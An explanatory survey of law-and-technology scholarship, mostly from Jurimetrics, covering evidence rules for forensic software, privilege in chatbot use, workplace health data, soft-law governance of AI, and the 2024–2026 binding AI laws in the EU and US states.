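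The Federal Judicial Center's guide states that courts have generally excluded such results, citing a federal decision in Ohio from the week before *Wakefield*. This seems too strong, since the court in *Wakefield* allowed them and Criminal Legal News reported in 2025 that most courts were reluctant to challenge the software.

Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, usually with five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) lists these as whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, whether its error rate is acceptable, whether there are standards for using it, and whether scientists generally accept it. New York's test uses only the last factor. Under the federal test, a judge in a case like Wakefield's would have had more reason to ask for the figures in the table.

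Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a program's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Law360's *New AI Evidence Rule Is A Good Start, But More Is Needed* describes it as applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without a human expert. The judge would still depend on information from the developer, which may claim that its code is a trade secret. In the New York City case, the defense got access to the code only because a judge ordered it.

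Risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, raise similar questions about error rates. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, notes that criminal risk assessments may not all use machine learning. If a score adds up points from a checklist, the defense can check the arithmetic by hand, but it would still need data to show whether the points predict either outcome.

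### Jurors, experts and privileged chats

The closest confirmed work in *Jurimetrics* is *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perception of Firearms Examination Testimony*, an experiment on human experts in the spring 2024 issue. Firearms examiners try to link a fired bullet or cartridge case to a particular gun, and jurors tend to find them highly persuasive. The experiment examines two ways the defense can respond. It can call its own examiner, who reaches a different conclusion, or a "methods expert", a research scientist who explains how well founded the technique is. According to the abstract in Criminal Law Library Blog, no earlier study had examined either. The blog gives the experiment's aims but not its findings.

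A defendant facing evidence from a DNA program has similar options. The defense can run the sample through a rival program or call a statistician to explain what the validation studies have not established. Jurors may not react to a machine as they do to a firearms examiner, so researchers would need a new experiment to measure the effect of either choice. Cross-examination is also more limited, because the lawyer can question only the person who ran or built the software.

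Rules of privilege keep some relevant evidence out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice, and a client can lose the privilege by sharing those communications with an outsider. In the same 2024 issue, Jordyn Tye's comment *Exploring the Intersections of Privacy and Generative AI* considers what this means for ChatGPT. In the abstract, Tye describes AI as changing how lawyers draft documents and communicate with clients, and notes that the United States has no privacy framework designed for the problem.

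Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's account of a fraud into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The company that runs the chatbot now has a copy, so the prosecution could argue that the lawyer gave up privilege by sharing the account with an outsider. The lawyer could reply that firms also keep client emails on other companies' servers without losing privilege. Which argument is stronger probably depends on the terms of service, particularly whether they let the company read the text or train a model on it. A person who describes the fraud to the chatbot before hiring a lawyer is in a weaker position because no lawyer is involved in the conversation.

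### Health data at work

People also give away sensitive information through their employers. *The Femtech Paradox* (Brown, 2021), the prize-winning article from volume 61 of *Jurimetrics*, examines the information that workplace wellness programs collect about women. "Femtech" means apps and wearable devices for women's health, such as those that track menstruation, fertility or menopause. Bentley University, where Elizabeth Brown teaches law, valued the industry at $22 billion in 2020.

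Employers run wellness programs largely because they pay for health insurance and hope healthier staff will cost less to insure. An employee who joins may get a smartwatch linked to an app, and an outside company collects and analyzes the data. Brown is concerned about what happens when the results reach the employer. A manager who learns that an employee is trying to get pregnant may decide she is a poor candidate for promotion. A company could also pick out workers with expensive conditions and reduce their duties.

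One of her examples is a popular menstrual tracking app that advises users on when in their cycle to brainstorm and when to give presentations. An employer with access to the data could take an employee off an important presentation on a day the app marks as unsuitable. If she sued for sex discrimination, the employer could argue that it had followed medical advice and that her sex played no part in the decision.

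The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 federal law on medical privacy, applies only to "covered entities". These do not include the outside companies that handle wellness data, although many workers assume that the law protects them. Many femtech apps also have forums where users discuss infertility, miscarriage or abortion. The support can be valuable, but an employee who often posts there and later sues for invasion of privacy may find it harder to persuade a court that she expected the information to stay private.

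Brown proposes a standard label for each app that lists in simple terms what data the app collects and who receives it. She also wants federal legislation to protect employees' health data, and points to the Protecting Personal Health Data Act, a 2019 Senate bill that would let people review, correct and delete their data and would set up a national task force. The Senate had not passed it by early 2022. Brown also argues that workers should be able to choose which parts of a wellness program to join without fear of losing their insurance or their job. This proposal is probably the most useful to an employee whose boss expects her to take part, since she could learn about the risk from a label but still be unable to refuse.

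The examples in Bentley's account describe what employers could do with the data, not what any named employer has done. They show that the law leaves room for this kind of discrimination, but not how common it is. In her abstract, Brown also accepts that the benefits of collecting health data at work may offset some of the harm. *Defining FemWork for Labour Futures*, which draws on her article, goes further and describes workplaces as having already become "surveillance regimes".

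Most of Brown's argument is about collecting data and would hold even if no employer used machine learning. A manager who reads in a report that a worker is pregnant can act on it without any model. The first of the three reasons in her abstract does involve algorithms. It is that biometric monitoring can be biased because of assumptions in its design and in the algorithms that interpret the data. Even these algorithms need not use machine learning. An app could use a single rule to report a possible pregnancy after a missed period.

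Machine learning would add a less visible risk. Suppose a company trains a model on its past promotions and employees' wellness data. If managers used to pass over women who became pregnant, the model could give low scores to women with similar data, even though nobody wrote a rule about pregnancy and no manager looked at the records. Brown's proposed right to opt out would help an employee keep her data away from such a model. It would help less with a device that is inaccurate for women because its designers tested it mainly on men. If many women opted out, the designers would have even less data to correct it.

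## The 2020 symposium on soft law for AI

Brown's proposed label for health apps would be soft law if app makers agreed on it among themselves and hard law if Congress required it. Hard law consists of the statutes, regulations and court decisions that courts or agencies can enforce. Soft law sets substantive expectations that government does not directly enforce. It includes professional guidelines, industry standards, certification programs, codes of conduct, and advice from a government agency that can't punish anyone for ignoring it.

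*Jurimetrics* devoted the first issue of the same volume, in fall 2020, to soft law. Marchant, Tournas and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez introduced the issue in *Governing Emerging Technologies Through Soft Law* (2020). Four articles looked at how soft law had worked for older technologies, and a fifth drew lessons for AI.

The Charles Koch Foundation funded the project, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*. Koch is an industrialist who has long supported groups that favor less regulation. Marchant's center at Arizona State, which co-publishes the journal, led the project. It began from the view that traditional regulation "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated", so it was hardly neutral, but the issue also includes an article quite skeptical of soft law.

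### Why the editors turned to soft law

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already explained why ordinary regulation suits AI poorly. AI develops faster than any regulatory system can keep up with, which lawyers call the pacing problem. It also crosses the boundaries between agencies. The same language model might help a bank screen borrowers, a hospital write up its notes and a school mark essays, and each has a different regulator. Some concerns, such as mass unemployment or people's relationships with machines, belong to no agency at all. Governments are also reluctant to hold back their own companies while other countries compete with them. Professional standards can apply across national borders, which statutes normally do not.

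Marchant considered soft law only a second-best option, but often "the only game in town". He predicted that comprehensive regulation of AI would not come for some time unless a disaster forced it.

In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, Adam Thierer (2020), then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made a similar argument about information and communications technology. He cited a Deloitte survey which found that agencies had never updated 67% of federal regulations. Some old rules still work, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does suggest that a mistake by Congress or an agency in a rule for AI could last a long time.

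### Small gains from environmental certification

The best data in the symposium are on the environment. In *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, Coglianese examined three voluntary programs, including ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization, a nongovernmental body, adopted it in 1996. A company sets its own goals, such as using less water, then writes procedures to meet them, monitors the results and makes changes. To be certified, it hires an outside auditor, at a reported cost of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The auditor checks whether the company has the required system but does not assess how clean the plant is, and the company need not publish the results.

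More than 485,000 facilities around the world have a certificate. Only about 7,500 of them are in the United States, where at least 370,000 facilities need permits under the main federal laws on air and water pollution.

The certificates' benefit is hard to measure because the companies that volunteer may already care about the environment and might have improved anyway. After correcting for this statistically, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found that certified facilities spent, on average, one week less out of compliance with government regulations than other facilities. For toxic emissions, Coglianese put the benefit at three percentiles at most, which would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. He added that even these gains might come from better paperwork and accounting rather than less pollution.

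Forest certification lets companies put a label on wood from well-managed forests. About 11% of the world's forests are certified. But in many countries people clear forests for farmland, and timber labels give farmers no reason to stop. Fewer than half of all countries have any land certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, the most widely used program.

LEED, a points system for green buildings, has mostly certified buildings based on their design documents, not the energy they use. In a review of the research, ten studies had results consistent with LEED buildings being more efficient in practice, and eight could not show that they were.

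Coglianese concluded that soft law may be better than nothing when a legislature is deadlocked, but that its effects can be small. He also warned that some of its apparent success may be due to the threat of hard law. A voluntary program can also weaken political support for a stronger law by making the problem seem dealt with.

### Video games, websites and domain names

Thierer was more favorable to soft law, partly because he compared it with the likely alternative, which in many cases was no governance. Coglianese wanted policymakers to compare it with hard law as well.

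Thierer's clearest example of successful soft law is the rating of video games. In the early 1990s, politicians wanted to restrict children's access to violent games, and in 1994 the industry set up its own ratings board. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo agreed to build consoles that let parents block games by rating. Courts later struck down state laws restricting the sale of games, and the voluntary ratings remain the main form of control.

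A similar idea failed on the web. In 1999 Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others formed the Internet Content Rating Association, which asked website owners to label their own pages so that browsers could filter them. Few owners did, so parents could either block all unlabeled pages and lose most of the web, or allow them all and filter out almost nothing. The organizers eventually gave up. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a later scheme for privacy labels, was also abandoned.

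Thierer's explanation is scale. The games board had to rate a limited number of professional products and persuade a few large companies to use the ratings, whereas the web schemes needed countless website owners to cooperate. Brown's label would likewise probably work much better if Apple and Google refused to list health apps without one, because most people get their apps from those two companies' stores.

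Internet domain names are another success. The US government had overseen the system that connects names such as example.org with numerical addresses. In 2016, after two years of international meetings among companies, governments and civil society groups, the government let its contract with ICANN, a California nonprofit, expire. ICANN now manages the system without its control. Critics object that a private organization has a monopoly, but the system works. Everyone who runs a network benefits when a name leads to the same place everywhere, so the participants had a strong reason to agree.

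Talks on facial recognition went worse because the participants wanted different things. A Commerce Department agency had invited companies and privacy groups to write a code for the technology's commercial use. The privacy groups wanted comprehensive restraints, and in 2015 they walked out together.

In cybersecurity, Thierer found that the government often encouraged a solution and left the details to industry. For example, the Federal Communications Commission pressed companies to find a technical solution to robocalls. The companies developed a standard for verifying callers, which the commission then promoted through formal regulatory action. Hard law can also fail. Thierer judged Congress's 2003 law against spam email largely ineffective.

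### What made firms comply

Yvonne Stevens wrote the symposium's article on the life sciences, and Diana Bowman wrote the one on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures and particles. Both taught at Arizona State. Marchant's work includes a well-known episode from each field.

In 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. Marchant credits them with pioneering the use of soft law for technology. AI researchers met at the same place in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, one of which is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why.

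Voluntary rules can gain some force, as they have in stem cell research. Marchant explained in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that leading journals require authors to show they followed agreed research standards. A scientist who ignores the standards may break no law but can't publish in those journals, which could badly damage their career.

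In nanotechnology, some insurers played the role that journals had played for stem cells, requiring companies to have a risk management program before they would provide liability coverage. Regulators had trouble defining what they would regulate because, as Marchant pointed out in *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, nobody had a definition of nanotechnology precise enough to defend in court. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law would do. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specifically for nanotechnology. An earlier *Jurimetrics* article, *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott and Marchant, 2012), had covered the voluntary programs. *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance* describes their implementation and effects as "inconsistent and limited".

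The symposium's final article, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), brought the four histories together. According to the abstract, it examined what had led companies and others to put soft law into practice. ASU News lists the questions behind the project, including which incentives persuade organizations to follow voluntary rules and what enforcement is possible without government.

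After further research with Gutierrez, Marchant answered in the Carnegie Council essay that soft law works better when people regard it as legitimate and when somebody outside government can credibly enforce it. The symposium's cases mostly fit the second condition. A game studio needs the console makers, so it has a reason to get its games rated. A company that fails an ISO 14001 audit can correct the problems and still receive its certificate, and at worst it loses the certificate.

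He also expected AI to be harder than the earlier technologies. Outsiders have trouble seeing how AI systems work, and many of the people affected don't understand them well enough to contribute meaningfully to the rules. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work together or improve their reputation, but following some AI guidelines, such as not using AI to manipulate customers, would mean giving up profit.

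### Rules that bind only the willing

The main objection to soft law is that it restrains only those who would have behaved well anyway. Marchant wrote in his 2019 paper that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. A company can also sign a vague set of principles to appear to have dealt with a problem. The main objection also explains why Coglianese had difficulty measuring the effect of ISO 14001, since good behavior by volunteers is weak evidence that the program they joined caused it.

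Marchant replied that soft law could be enforced indirectly. Besides enforcement by insurers and journals, he suggested that funders could require researchers to follow a code, and that companies could require certification from their business partners. The Federal Trade Commission, which has power over deceptive business practices, could also act when a company breaks a public promise.

If a company announces that it will test its hiring software for bias and never does, the commission could treat the announcement as deceptive. A competitor that made no such promise would not face this risk, so enforcement could discourage companies from making specific promises.

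If a company ignores a well-known voluntary standard and someone gets hurt, a court hearing a liability suit may treat this as evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care, even if it never promised to follow the standard. Thierer saw a related fairness problem with agency advice, and asked whether regulators should hold companies to best practices that never went through formal rulemaking.

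Indirect enforcement is a good answer to the objection when an outsider has power over the company and is willing to use it. But the objection is still partly right, because the trade commission and the courts are institutions of hard law.

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant later described a database of 634 soft law programs for AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Only about 30% of the programs had a publicly disclosed mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

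The 30% figure could understate or overstate how many programs are enforced. It misses codes that contain nothing about enforcement but are enforced by a journal or insurer. It also includes programs that mention internal committees or procedures, which may do very little. The database shows what the programs contained, not whether anyone obeyed them. Even so, most of them contained nothing about enforcement, which Marchant considered essential. In a later special issue of another publication, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael wrote that agreement on broad principles is not enough without incentives to carry them out.

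Public bodies created 36% of the programs in the database, so soft law is not just self-regulation by industry. Many of these bodies could presumably turn to binding rules if companies ignored the voluntary ones.

With so many programs, a company may struggle to find out which ones apply to it. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a coordinating committee to keep track of them and identify gaps and contradictions. Marchant admitted that he did not know who would pay for the committee or how it would earn people's trust.

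### How self-driving cars communicate

Gutierrez returned to soft law in the spring 2024 issue of *Jurimetrics* with an article on the communication capabilities of self-driving cars. In the part of the abstract reproduced by Criminal Law Library Blog, he argues that soft law can "dynamically manage" the effects of AI, and gives these cars as one application. According to the title, the rules must balance safety, infrastructure support, security and the profit motive.

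Communication should be one of the easier cases for soft law. If a car skids on ice and warns the cars behind it, the warning is useful only if cars from other manufacturers can read it. Every manufacturer therefore gains from a common format, much as every network gains from common domain names.

Security is harder to govern through soft law because a manufacturer can save money with weak protection, while drivers of other makes may crash if a hacker uses its cars to send false warnings. A voluntary security standard would probably need backing from an insurer or a regulator.

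Marchant noted in 2021 that more than a dozen governments had published guidelines for self-driving vehicles. He thought companies in this field had a reason to follow voluntary standards because they wanted to avoid formal regulation, which could cost them more. Formal regulation is the background threat that Coglianese described, and the threat works only as long as companies believe the government might act.

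### Soft law after the binding AI laws

Governments have now begun to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

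Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes their main requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

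A safety framework is a company's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before any law required it. The states have therefore made a piece of soft law compulsory. Marchant expected this in 2019, when he wrote that soft law sometimes "hardens" into regulation. SB 53 is a much better example than the one he gave, a California resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, because the resolution was not binding.

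His forecast about comprehensive regulation has been less accurate. The EU passed a broad law within about five years, without a disaster forcing it to. The American laws are closer to the piecemeal regulation he expected, since they come from individual states and apply mainly to a few large companies.

These laws partly resolve the objection about unwilling companies, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework. But developers still write much of the framework themselves, and in this respect the laws resemble ISO 14001. Coglianese's findings give reason to doubt that requiring a company to have a plan will make it much safer. The comparison is imperfect, because ISO 14001 is voluntary and its audit results are private, whereas the frameworks are compulsory and public. The Illinois audits may eventually show whether developers follow their frameworks.

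Soft law also remains useful for filling in the details of hard law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The state laws on frontier models also don't cover small developers or many everyday uses of AI, so the case for soft law in those areas is much the same as it was in 2020.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) criticized both approaches in *Regulatory Markets*, published in the winter issue of *Jurimetrics*. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies the new laws cover. They argue that legislatures and agencies can't turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough, but that if governments leave technical standards to industry, private companies decide questions of value that voters should control, such as how much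 risk to accept in return for faster innovation. They point out that hard law has this problem too, because almost all government efforts to regulate AI have relied on outside standards organizations.

Their solution is to license private regulators. For hiring software, a government might prohibit practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Private firms would then compete to develop ways to prevent these practices, and each would have to show the government that its method worked before it got a license. Employers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could inspect their software and penalize violations. The government would audit the regulators.

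The risk is that employers would choose the most lenient regulator. ISO 14001 has a similar weakness, because companies hire their own auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, but officials would need enough expertise to tell a good regulator from a bad one. Judging regulators may still be easier than writing the technical rules, particularly where officials can count the results, such as accidents or fraudulent transactions. It would be much harder for a danger that has not yet caused harm, because there would be no results to measure.
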